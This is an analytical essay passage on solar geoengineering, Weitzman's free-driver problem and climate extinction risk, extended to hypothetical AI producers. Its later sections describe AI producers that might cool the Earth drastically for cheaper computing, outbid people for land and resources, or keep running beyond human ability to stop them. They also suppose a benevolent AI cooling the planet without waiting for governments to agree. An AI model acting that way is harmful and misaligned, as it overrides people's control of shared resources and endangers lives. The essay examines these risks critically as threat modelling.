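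Smith and Wagner counted only the cost of delivery. *Don’t Believe Everything That You Read* (2018), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, objected that a responsible programme would have other costs, and Wagner agreed. Smith and Wagner themselves mention a rough estimate that monitoring the effects might add $3 billion a year. Many governments could still afford the programme, since about 50 countries then had military budgets above $3 billion.

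More recent estimates suggest that fewer countries or companies could afford solar geoengineering. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reports that Smith described a scheme to cool only the poles, which would need about $15 billion for new and larger airports, and said that only the largest economies could afford it. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

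### Why the country that wants the most cooling decides

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, pointed out that this low cost creates the opposite of the free-rider problem. Countries cut emissions too little because a cut that costs a country $50 might save it only $20. Cooling could cost a country much less than it gains, so its government would do as much as it liked and ignore the effect on others. Weitzman called such a country a free driver. A treaty against free driving has to restrain an eager country instead of getting reluctant ones to act.

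Suppose that a cold country wants 0.2°C of cooling, a mild country 0.5°C and a hot country 1.5°C. If cooling costs almost nothing and nobody can undo it, the hot country adds particles until the Earth has cooled by 1.5°C. The other two would have liked some cooling but now have far too much, and they can do nothing about it except stop their own flights. In general:

cooling the world gets = the largest amount that any one country wants

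At Smith and Wagner's price per tonne, 1.5°C of cooling would cost about $20 billion a year, roughly a quarter of India's military spending. The actual cost would probably be higher, because at larger doses the droplets grow bigger, reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner.

Weitzman assumes that too much cooling harms a country more than too little, because it exposes people to risks that nobody understands well. He suggests counting each degree of excess three times as heavily as each degree of shortfall. In the example, the harm to each country is then:

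| Cooling | Cold country | Mild country | Hot country | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.2°C | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5°C | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.5°C | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 6.9 |

The free driver's choice is by far the worst for the three countries together, worse even than no cooling, but this result depends on how the harms of too much and too little cooling are weighted. If they were weighted equally, the totals for 1.5°C and for no cooling would be almost the same (2.3 and 2.2). If the mild country also wanted 0.7°C, the free driver would do less harm than inaction, a possibility Weitzman allows for in a footnote. An uninvited intervention can leave the world better off than no intervention, even though nearly everybody would have preferred less of it.

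### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposes an international assembly in which each country's votes are proportional to its population. Raising the amount of cooling would take at least three quarters of the votes, but lowering it would take only one quarter.

If the three countries have equal populations, all of them vote for the first 0.2°C of cooling. A proposal for 0.5°C then fails, because the mild and hot countries have only two thirds of the votes. If the hot country had already cooled the Earth by 1.5°C, the cold country's third would be enough to reduce the cooling to 0.2°C. The voting stops at the amount with the lowest total harm in the table. Weitzman proves that this always happens when the majority needed matches the weights. For a ratio of three to one, the majority needed is three quarters. For equal weights it is a simple majority, and the countries would choose 0.5°C.

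Unlike emissions treaties, the rule would not require governments to negotiate who pays, a question that has held up climate agreements, because cooling is so cheap. But the proof assumes that the ratio of harm from too much cooling to harm from too little is the same for every country, and Weitzman says he has no strong basis for that. He also calls the proposal naive, because countries have rarely agreed to let international votes bind them.

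The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule is a partial precedent for voting on how much to cool the planet. The climate convention allows a three-quarters vote on amendments as a last resort, but its members have never adopted a voting rule for ordinary decisions. Weighting votes by population would make agreement even harder, since the United States has about 4% of the world's people and might be outvoted on the use of its own aircraft. China and India together have more than a third, enough to lower the amount of cooling whenever they agreed.

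### Students playing the cooling game

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. Each pair of students represented a country. The experimenters called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate, so that opinions about geoengineering would not affect the results.

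In the main part of the experiment, six pairs played together for 15 rounds. The ideal total for the group to produce was 2 units for two of the pairs, 6 for another two, and 10 for the last two. A pair lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 points for each unit of difference between the group's total and its own ideal. A pair that wanted a higher total therefore gained 6 points by adding a unit, so the pairs that wanted 10 could be expected to keep adding units until the total reached 10, although the group as a whole would earn the most at 6.

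The average total was 9.8 units, and the pairs who wanted 10 produced most of it. The groups earned 82% of what they could have earned at the best level, close to the 87% the theory predicted. Pairs who wanted 10 earned 65% more than pairs who wanted 2.

Half of the students played a version in which they could also cancel units that others had produced, as a country might try to warm a planet that another had cooled. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level for the group. But the groups earned only 34% of the possible amount, and all three types of pair did worse than students who could not cancel units.

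The total varied widely around its average. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, at or below zero in about 23%, and at or above 15 in about 16%. Pairs wasted some effort cancelling one another's work, but the swings caused twice the loss. Each pair had to guess what five others would do, and wrong guesses pushed the total far too high or too low. The swings shrank with practice but never stopped.

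The players in the experiment were students playing for about 20 euros, not governments. The pairs could not talk to one another, knew exactly what each unit of geoengineering would do, and could not threaten anyone with sanctions or war. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that communication would probably improve the results. Their experiment confirms that people follow the incentives Weitzman described when nothing else is at stake, but countries would have much more at stake.

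### Whether other countries could stop a free driver

Countries might be able to undo unwanted cooling, though Weitzman assumed this would be difficult. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) call undoing the cooling "counter-geoengineering" and describe two methods. A country could release something that warms the planet, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, or neutralise the particles that cool it. Nobody has built a working system of either type.

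The threat of counter-geoengineering alone might change what a free driver does. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, modelled two countries that can both cool and warm the planet. Depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are, the countries may escalate and both lose, sign a treaty to leave the climate alone, or agree on a shared amount of cooling. Only the shared programme definitely leaves the two better off. The researchers acknowledge in a CCCEP commentary, *Engineering the planet’s temperature*, that real negotiations would involve many countries, which may care about rain as well as temperature. The experiment in Bologna suggests that more players would make escalation and error more likely, at least if they could not negotiate.

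Older methods of pressure might work better. A free driver would need to fly for decades, and Smith and Wagner point out that nobody could hide thousands of flights a year by aircraft the size of airliners. In their plan, aircraft release sulphur dioxide at 15 and 30 degrees north and south of the equator, and no country has territory at all four latitudes. A country that followed the plan alone would have to borrow bases from others or fly much longer routes, which would roughly double the cost. Its opponents would have seven years' notice while it developed the aircraft, and could then impose sanctions, close their airspace or attack the runways.

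In 2011 the political scientist Joshua Horton called the fear of countries acting alone a myth, arguing that governments would have strong reasons to cooperate. This seems right for small and medium-sized countries, which others could punish at little risk to themselves, but it is less convincing for a great power. As Parker and colleagues note, there might be few ways to stop a powerful state that was determined to cool the planet. India, for example, has nuclear weapons, a very large economy and hundreds of millions of people exposed to extreme heat. If it started cooling the planet, other countries would probably not bomb its airfields to stop it.

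No country has yet tried solar geoengineering. *Resisted Technological Temptation*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists geoengineering among the technologies that people could have pursued and did not. It estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and judges that the programme might be a net benefit for some actors. The lack of any attempt therefore counts against a simple reading of Weitzman's model, in which any country with the money and the motive goes ahead. One deterrent missing from the model is the blame a government would face for every drought and flood after it changed the world's weather, including those it had not caused. But this restraint has not been severely tested, because the aircraft do not exist and warming has only recently approached 1.5°C. A government facing a heatwave that killed a million people might worry less about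 blame.

### Companies, bans and trials up to late 2026

In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without permission. Its founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them in 2025.

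Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" on the claim that a gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. On Smith and Wagner's figures, a gram would offset only about a fifth of a tonne. The company releases far too little sulphur dioxide for anyone to measure its effect on temperature.

Three Israeli physicists, two of whom had worked for their government's nuclear programme, founded Stardust Solutions in 2023, and the company has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Stardust is developing its own reflective particles and the equipment to release and track them, and hopes to sell the whole system to governments. The company says its particles would avoid the ozone damage and acid rain that sulphur can cause, but by April 2026 it had not disclosed what they were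 made of.

Reports conflict on Stardust's plans for outdoor testing. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that experiments could begin in April. According to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), the chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said that the company would not test outdoors until specific rules existed. A company that waits for government customers is not a free driver, but Stardust could create free drivers by selling a finished system to countries that could never have developed one.

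Tennessee became the first American state to ban solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that the ordinary trails behind aircraft are secret chemical releases. A state can punish a release in its own territory, but particles released elsewhere would still spread over it.

Publicly funded research has moved slowly. Harvard planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. It called off the test after the Saami, the region's indigenous people, objected, and it ended the project in 2024. The British research agency ARIA committed about £57 million in 2025 to a programme that includes a few small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon was to carry samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring them back down. Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist,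 said in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) that people worry less about such experiments than about what they will lead to.

Solar geoengineering is becoming a more respectable subject. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). They remained divided over money, rules and whether anyone should ever go ahead with it. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an appeal against public funding for the technology.

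No treaty clearly forbids one country from cooling the planet. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but the decision is not binding, exempts small scientific studies, and does not apply to the United States, which never joined the convention. A 1977 treaty bans hostile changes to the environment, but it would not cover a government that said it was protecting its people from heat. Governments failed to agree on a resolution about solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seek a strategic advantage from these technologies while the rules lag behind.

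### AI actors as free drivers

Free driving would be a different route to an uninhabitable Earth from the one in the argument from precedent. In climate change, many actors each add a little harm, so persuading most of them to stop would remove most of it. A free driver can cause the harm alone, so persuading 99 out of 100 actors would not prevent it if the last one acted. If each of 100 AI producers had an independent 1% chance of wanting an extreme climate, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

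The danger from the hot country in the example is limited because its own people have to live in the climate it chooses. All three countries want temperatures that suit humans, and their preferences differ by only 1.3°C. An AI producer might not have that limit. If one joined the example, it might want 8°C of cooling because its computers run more cheaply in cold air.

The world then gets 8°C of cooling, which is 6.5°C too much for the hot country that used to decide for everyone. By Weitzman's weights, the total harm to the three countries rises to 65.4, from 6.9 before the producer arrived. That total understates the harm, because his formula counts every extra degree equally. The Earth would be slightly colder than at the coldest point of the last ice age, when ice covered most of Canada and Scandinavia. Small groups of people survived that climate, but nobody has ever farmed in it. A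 producer that wanted 30°C of cooling might kill everyone.

At $1,400 a tonne, enough sulphur dioxide to cool the Earth by 8°C would cost about $110 billion a year, less than a thousandth of the world's income. The cost would probably be several times higher, because each extra tonne cools less at such high doses, and sulphur might not produce that much cooling at all. But a producer that could build industry quickly might find a better particle or put mirrors in orbit.

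It is much clearer that an AI producer could afford to cool the Earth than that it would want to. Cooling it by 8°C would mean reflecting roughly 4% of the sunlight the planet now absorbs, so a producer that ran on solar panels would lose power. Many producers might not care about the temperature, in which case they would not be free drivers, but they could still do harm as a side effect of their work.

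Producers with different needs could also fight over the climate. One might add particles to cool the air for its computers while another, which relied on solar power, removed them. The students in Bologna did very badly even though their average was almost perfect, because the total kept swinging between extremes. Crops would likewise fail if the climate swung sharply from year to year, even if its average over a decade suited people well.

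The pressures that have restrained countries might also restrain an AI producer, especially if it depended on governments. It could not hide its flights any better than a country could, and while governments controlled the airfields, factories and electricity, they could stop it more easily than they could stop India. A producer with its own mines, power stations and defences would be more like a great power with no voters, foreign trade or farmland to lose. Other producers might still resist it if they preferred the present climate.

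In theory, Weitzman's voting rule would limit what the fourth actor could do. With a quarter of the votes, that actor could help the mild and hot countries raise the cooling from 0.2 to 0.5°C, but no further. The rule would fail if AI systems themselves counted as voters, because an owner could win any vote by making enough copies of its systems. The rule would also need a means of enforcement.

### An AI that repaired the climate

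The same power could do a lot of good. A capable AI system that cared about people could cool the Earth modestly, spread the particles evenly between the hemispheres, and keep spare aircraft ready in case some failed. It would not have to wait for nearly 200 governments to agree on a text. Poor countries that have waited years for money from the loss and damage fund might welcome the help.

The cold, mild and hot countries would still disagree about how much cooling to provide, even if the system had good intentions. It could choose 0.5°C and compensate the cold country for its losses, but somebody would have to accept its judgement of what those losses were worth.

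It might also be mistaken about the effects. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, the one that does is likely to be the one that most underestimates the harm. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet, and all want what is best. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one reaches a more favourable estimate and goes ahead. Several well-meaning AI systems would face the same problem if they judged independently. They could reduce it by acting only when most of the others agreed, which is close to what Weitzman's three-quarters rule requires.

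People would also come to depend on whoever kept the particles in the air, because the hidden warming would return if they stopped. Ending that dependence would require removing carbon dioxide as well. Lowering the temperature by 1°C that way would mean burying about 2,200 billion tonnes of the gas. At around 2,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne, that would take as much energy as the world now uses in 27 years. This is far beyond what any government could pay for today, but an economy that used a hundred times as much energy as today's could supply it in about three months, if it could get rid of the heat.

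## Why climate change is rarely rated an extinction risk

Few researchers expect global warming to kill everyone, though an AI producer that cooled the Earth by 30°C might. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI. The low risk from climate change weakens the argument from precedent, which treats climate change as a model for something much deadlier. How much it weakens the argument depends on why climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, because only some of the reasons would also apply to an AI industry.

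### What the estimates count

Ord's figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. He said that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. Ord roughly estimated the direct effects of warming and judged that they would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Kemp (2023) objects in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that people could die out on a planet that was still partly habitable.

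Others have given lower figures. John Halstead, who wrote a 2022 report on climate change and humanity's future, put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 1 in 100,000 and said he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also rates the risk below Ord's figure, and thinks most of the danger is indirect, because warming might make a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely.

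Surveys provide little evidence of how experts rate the extinction risk from climate change. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and skilled amateur forecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but the organisers did not ask for a separate figure for climate change. In 2021, the journal *Nature* asked IPCC authors how hot the world would get. Over 60% of respondents expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but this does not show how likely they thought extinction was.

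Kemp calls Ord's precise figure largely baseless, since even the best forecasters of world events have little accuracy beyond a year. This is a fair criticism of the precision, but a reader can check the physical reasons for a low estimate without trusting the number.

### How far carbon dioxide can heat the planet

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation most strongly in a narrow band of wavelengths, and at the centre of that band the air already absorbs nearly all of it. Extra gas has its effect mainly at the edges of the band. Each doubling of the concentration therefore adds about as much heating as the last, and on the IPCC's central estimate it eventually warms the Earth by 3°C:

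eventual warming = 3°C × number of doublings since 1750

Raising carbon dioxide from 278 parts per million to 556 gives 3°C of warming, raising it to 1,112 gives 6°C, and raising it to 2,224 gives 9°C. The last 3°C takes four times as much added carbon dioxide as the first.

This rule offers less protection than it seems to, because the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows. The supply of fossil fuel is a firmer limit. In 2016 Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues simulated burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which is near the low end of estimates for all the fossil fuel in the ground. This would release about 18,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their models projected warming of 6.4 to 9.5°C. The rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide gives 8.2°C, which is within that range.

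Warming of 8°C would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history. But at today's rate, people would take more than 350 years to emit enough carbon to cause it, and much of the fossil fuel they would need to burn would cost more to extract than anyone would pay for it.

A worse possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming evaporates water and the water vapour traps more heat until the oceans are gone. This probably happened on Venus. On Earth, the oceans could start to escape into space well before a full runaway. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the threshold for this "moist greenhouse" at an average surface temperature of about 57°C, or 42°C above today's. At 3°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, reaching it would take 14 doublings. The atmosphere would then contain more than four times as many carbon dioxide molecules as it now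 contains molecules of all kinds. The calculation is crude, because each doubling may cause more warming on a hotter planet, but the margin is very large.

According to Kemp, the IPCC said in 2009 that human activity had "virtually no chance" of causing a runaway like that on Venus. He adds that newer studies of clouds make it unclear whether this judgement still holds. In one simple model, the sheets of low cloud that shade parts of the subtropical ocean break up suddenly at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which adds about 8°C to any earlier warming. The doubling rule gives a little over 6°C at that concentration, so the total would exceed 14°C.

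This is the weakest point in the physical case against extinction, because there is enough fossil fuel to reach 1,200 parts per million. The carbon dioxide concentration is now about 427 parts per million and rises by 2 or 3 a year, so reaching 1,200 would take some 250 to 400 years at that pace. Kemp says the concentration could come close to that level by the end of this century, but that would require something like the highest-emissions scenario climate scientists use, which he agrees has become increasingly unlikely.

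### Where people could still live

People lose excess heat mainly by sweating, which works only if the air can take up more water. The wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth, measures the combined effect of heat and humidity. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours.

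In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some places would begin to reach this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 to 12°C, the regions where most people now live would reach it. Balbi and Lingam note that an earlier study of waste heat used 12°C of warming as its limit for this reason, though they think the true limit could be lower. Later laboratory tests found that young, healthy volunteers begin to overheat in humid air at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C, so heat would kill many people well before 7°C of warming.

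Even 12°C of warming would leave some land where people could survive outdoors all year, probably including much of Siberia, northern Canada and Patagonia, and high plateaus such as Tibet. In hotter regions, humid heat would be lethal only in certain seasons, and people with electricity could shelter in cooled rooms. Billions might die, but humid heat alone would not kill everyone.

Damage to other species might matter sooner than heat stress. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2018 study by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, who modelled how losing one species leads to the loss of those that depend on it. In their model, rapid warming of about 6°C was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Kemp cites a 2021 analysis that put the threshold for a mass extinction at 5.2°C.

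Humans could survive a mass extinction because they can grow crops and store food, and they already live in almost every climate. Early primates also thrived about 50 million years ago, when the Earth was more than 6°C warmer. But Kemp points out that today's warming could be ten times as fast as the warming in the worst mass extinction on record, which would give other species much less time to adapt. Farming depends on some of those species, so past climates are only partly reassuring.

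### How much warming to expect by 2100

The UN Environment Programme's annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares governments' climate plans with their targets. The 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, and more after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and to 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

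UNEP gives such projections at a likelihood of 66%, as OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026) notes for the 2.6°C figure. This leaves roughly a one-in-three chance of more warming than projected. On current policies, there is a 25% chance of passing 3°C this century and a 6% chance of staying below 2°C, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) puts the chance of more than 3.4°C at 10%. Climate Action Tracker's independent *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) reports similar results, with 2.7°C on current policies and 1.9°C in its most optimistic scenario.

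All of these figures are far below the 7°C at which Sherwood and Huber's limit first appears, but they are based on the assumption that warming will slow. According to Portfolio, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record and found recent warming of about 0.35°C a decade. If warming continued at that rate, it would reach 4.0°C in 2100. Part of the recent rate probably comes from cleaner air, because less sulphur pollution means less reflected sunlight, and this contribution will end once the pollution is gone.

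In 2024, UNEP projected 3.1°C of warming under current policies. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered this to 2.8°C, and the figure has not fallen since. The projection based on pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C in a year. A co-author, Anne Olhoff, attributes the rise to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

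UNEP also concludes that people can no longer prevent warming from exceeding 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C, at least for a time. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints parts of the summary, describes the lowest path still available, in which warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but they have pledged cuts of 11 to 15%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne, this would take nearly four years of the world's current energy use.

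### How people respond to warming

Climate change could still do a great deal of harm within these physical limits, but people's responses reduce it. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2020 Cyclone Amphan, one of the strongest storms ever measured in the Bay of Bengal, killed fewer than 150 people in Bangladesh and India, because the two governments had moved more than two million people to shelter. The storms were as dangerous as before, but by 2020 people had radios, forecasts and concrete buildings.

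Adaptation depends on a society that works. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. The first left few signs of trouble, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting breakdown. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had already weakened the city before the second drought.

People can also move. According to Kemp, most of humanity has lived for thousands of years in places with an average annual temperature of around 13°C, and that zone will shift towards the poles as the planet warms. Governments may close their borders to people trying to follow it, which could cause enormous suffering. But closed borders would not endanger people already living in cooler countries, so they make extinction only a little more likely.

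Emissions cuts take a long time to have an effect, but warming is also gradual. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Governments can therefore delay for decades, as they have, and still change course long before the planet approaches 7°C. Growth in greenhouse gas emissions has already slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and cheaper clean energy has also helped.

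Progress is uneven, however. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Climate Action Tracker judges that governments' efforts have essentially stalled for five years. Such slow progress may be enough to avoid extinction but not very serious damage.

### Kemp's case for taking extinction seriously

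*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that scientists have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. A later chapter by Kemp gives part of the evidence. Researchers searched the IPCC's reports for mentions of particular temperatures and found that fewer than 10% were of 3°C or more. UNEP currently estimates a one-in-four chance of passing 3°C, so warming that severe gets a much smaller share of the mentions than its probability.

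Moderate emissions could also cause extreme warming if the climate is very sensitive. Kemp says that a doubling of greenhouse gases would carry an 18% chance of at least 4.5°C. He also reports the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, which leaves roughly a one-in-six chance of anything above 4°C, so his 18% looks high. The disagreement is fairly small, and both estimates make very high warming too likely to dismiss.

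Kemp's main argument is that warming is more likely to kill people through war, famine and disease than directly, and that each of these would leave survivors less able to cope with the next. His illustrative story begins in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because AI systems raised demand for power. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts injecting particles into the stratosphere. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The survivors of the nuclear winter can't resume the injections, so the warming that the particles had masked returns within decades. Diseases spread from wild animals, a modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

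Kemp presents the story as speculation. Any sequence with so many steps is very unlikely to happen exactly as described, but there could be thousands of other sequences that end the same way, and nobody knows how to add them up. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on:

added extinction risk = increase in the chance of a nuclear war × chance that such a war ends in extinction

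Suppose warming raises the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%. If one such war in 100 led to extinction, warming would add an extinction risk of 1 in 2,000. If one in 1,000 did, the added risk would be 1 in 20,000. Both results lie between Halstead's estimate and Ord's. The added risk would reach 1 in 100 only if a fifth of such wars led to extinction.

Kemp cites an estimate that a full-scale nuclear war could kill more than five billion people. As many as three billion might survive, and later disasters would have to reach every inhabited island and valley to kill them all. Kemp can reply that a war in a hot, damaged world would be harder to survive than the same war today, which is why he thinks people should study these threats together. He objects to asking whether climate change is an existential risk, because no single hazard is likely to cause extinction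 by itself. He thinks researchers should instead estimate the total risk that a society creates.

*Climate Endgame* argued that researchers had neglected catastrophic outcomes. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in 2022 that researchers had overused catastrophic scenarios, since many studies of climate damage rely on the highest-emissions scenario. Both may be right, because many studies estimate single effects of extreme warming, such as the loss of wheat harvests, but very few examine how those effects would combine, including whether a government would survive the resulting famine.

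Kemp concludes that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to human extinction, and that the same is true of every other suspected cause. The risk can still be estimated as low, as long as nobody treats the estimate as a measurement. Kemp's argument is a good reason to treat Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 as uncertain and to study the worst cases, but it doesn't identify a likely route to extinction.

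### Which of these limits would protect people from an AI industry

Climate change is therefore a precedent for unintended damage, but not for extinction. The best-understood reasons why warming is unlikely to kill everyone are physical limits on carbon dioxide, and those limits might not apply to whatever an AI industry did.

| Limit on the harm from climate change | Whether it would hold for an AI industry |
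|---|---|
| Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same heating | Yes, for carbon dioxide, but not for waste heat |
| Fossil carbon is finite | Yes, for fuel, but rock contains far more carbon |
| A moist or runaway greenhouse is far off | Only if energy use stays below a few thousand times today's |
| Humid heat would spare some land | Yes, unless industry took over that land |
| People can adapt | Only if they can still get electricity, materials and food |
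| People can move | Only if there is somewhere left to go |
| People can cut emissions | Only if they could make AI producers stop in time |

The first two limits are facts of physics and geology, so they would hold whoever burned the fuel. An AI industry that ran on coal would have the same supply as people do, but it could burn it faster, which would leave people less time to adapt. If it emitted 100 times as much carbon dioxide as the world does now, it would take less than four years to pass the total that people would take 350 years to reach.

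Industry can also release carbon from limestone, which manufacturers heat to make cement. This gives off about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting the fuel burned. A cement industry 100 times larger would release 160 billion tonnes a year even if its kilns ran on solar power, which would warm the planet by about 0.7°C a decade. The supply would not run out, because the Earth has vastly more carbon in limestone than in coal, oil and gas. Producers could capture the gas, but they would have to pay to do so.

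Cool land might protect people less reliably from an AI industry than from warming. Computers are cheaper to run in cold air, so producers might want the same parts of Canada and Siberia that people would retreat to. Some harms would leave no refuge. If industry used up the oxygen, as in Critch's story, people in Tibet would be worse off than people at sea level because the air there is already thinner.

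The social limits all require people to keep some control over resources. Bangladesh could build storm shelters because its people could buy concrete and its government could choose where to put it. If people owned little in an AI-run economy, producers might outbid them for both the concrete and the land.

### Heat without carbon

Waste heat is the clearest example of how an industry could warm the Earth without being constrained by the limits on carbon. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 2,000 trillion watts over the whole Earth, roughly 100 times the rate at which people now use energy. An industry that used energy at that rate would give off as much heat, even if it ran entirely on nuclear power.

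Balbi and Lingam calculate the effect of waste heat from the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. With their figures for the Earth, the formula is:

warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin, and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs in watts per square metre. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Today's waste heat of 0.04 watts per square metre warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. A hundred times as much waste heat would warm it by about 1.2°C.

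A doubling of carbon dioxide causes about 3°C because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and because melting ice exposes darker ground. The formula leaves these effects out, and they would amplify waste heat too. Balbi and Lingam accordingly say that their results probably underestimate the warming. Without any amplification, the formula gives these figures for their two thresholds, 6°C and 42°C, and for Sherwood and Huber's 12°C:

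| Warming | Possible result | Energy use compared with today's | Time to reach it at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubled every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity | about 510 times | 315 years | 18 years |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans | about 1,060 times | 350 years | 20 years |
| 42°C | Oceans start to escape into space | about 4,300 times | 420 years | 24 years |

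If waste heat caused as much warming per watt as carbon dioxide does, about 400 times today's energy use would warm the Earth by 12°C. Each further 3°C of warming takes twice as much carbon dioxide as the last 3°C did, but it would take only about the same amount of extra waste heat each time. A fuel shortage would not stop the growth in energy use, since uranium and the hydrogen in seawater contain far more energy than coal.

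Balbi and Lingam find that a planet whose energy use grew by 1% a year would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years. They present this as a simple model, not a forecast, and acknowledge that growth might slow or move into space. The last column of the table is even more speculative, because an economy growing that fast would have to build as many power stations in the final two years as in all previous years combined.

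Solar power would reduce the problem of waste heat, but less so on bright ground. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel, which turned all the light falling on it into electricity, would add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear plant with the same output. The extra heat comes from sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. On dark ground this low efficiency adds little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the light anyway. But in deserts, where there is most room for solar farms, bright sand may reflect 35% of the light while a panel reflects 10%, so a solar farm could add 25 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity.

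Waste heat from a hundredfold increase in energy use would cause only the kind of damage people already expect from carbon dioxide. To make most of the Earth uninhabitable, an industry would have to grow several times larger than that and keep running as the temperature rose. Waste heat fades soon after the machines stop, so it could cause extinction only if the producers had no need to shut them down or nobody could force the producers to.

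## Emitters who need the biosphere and producers who would not

The directors of a coal company have to breathe, eat and keep cool, so they would want to stop before the Earth became unlivable. Their company also needs miners, customers and a government that lets it dig, which gives people several ways to make it stop. An AI producer might have none of these needs. No emitter in the history of climate change has been in that position, so the comparison with AI is weakest here.

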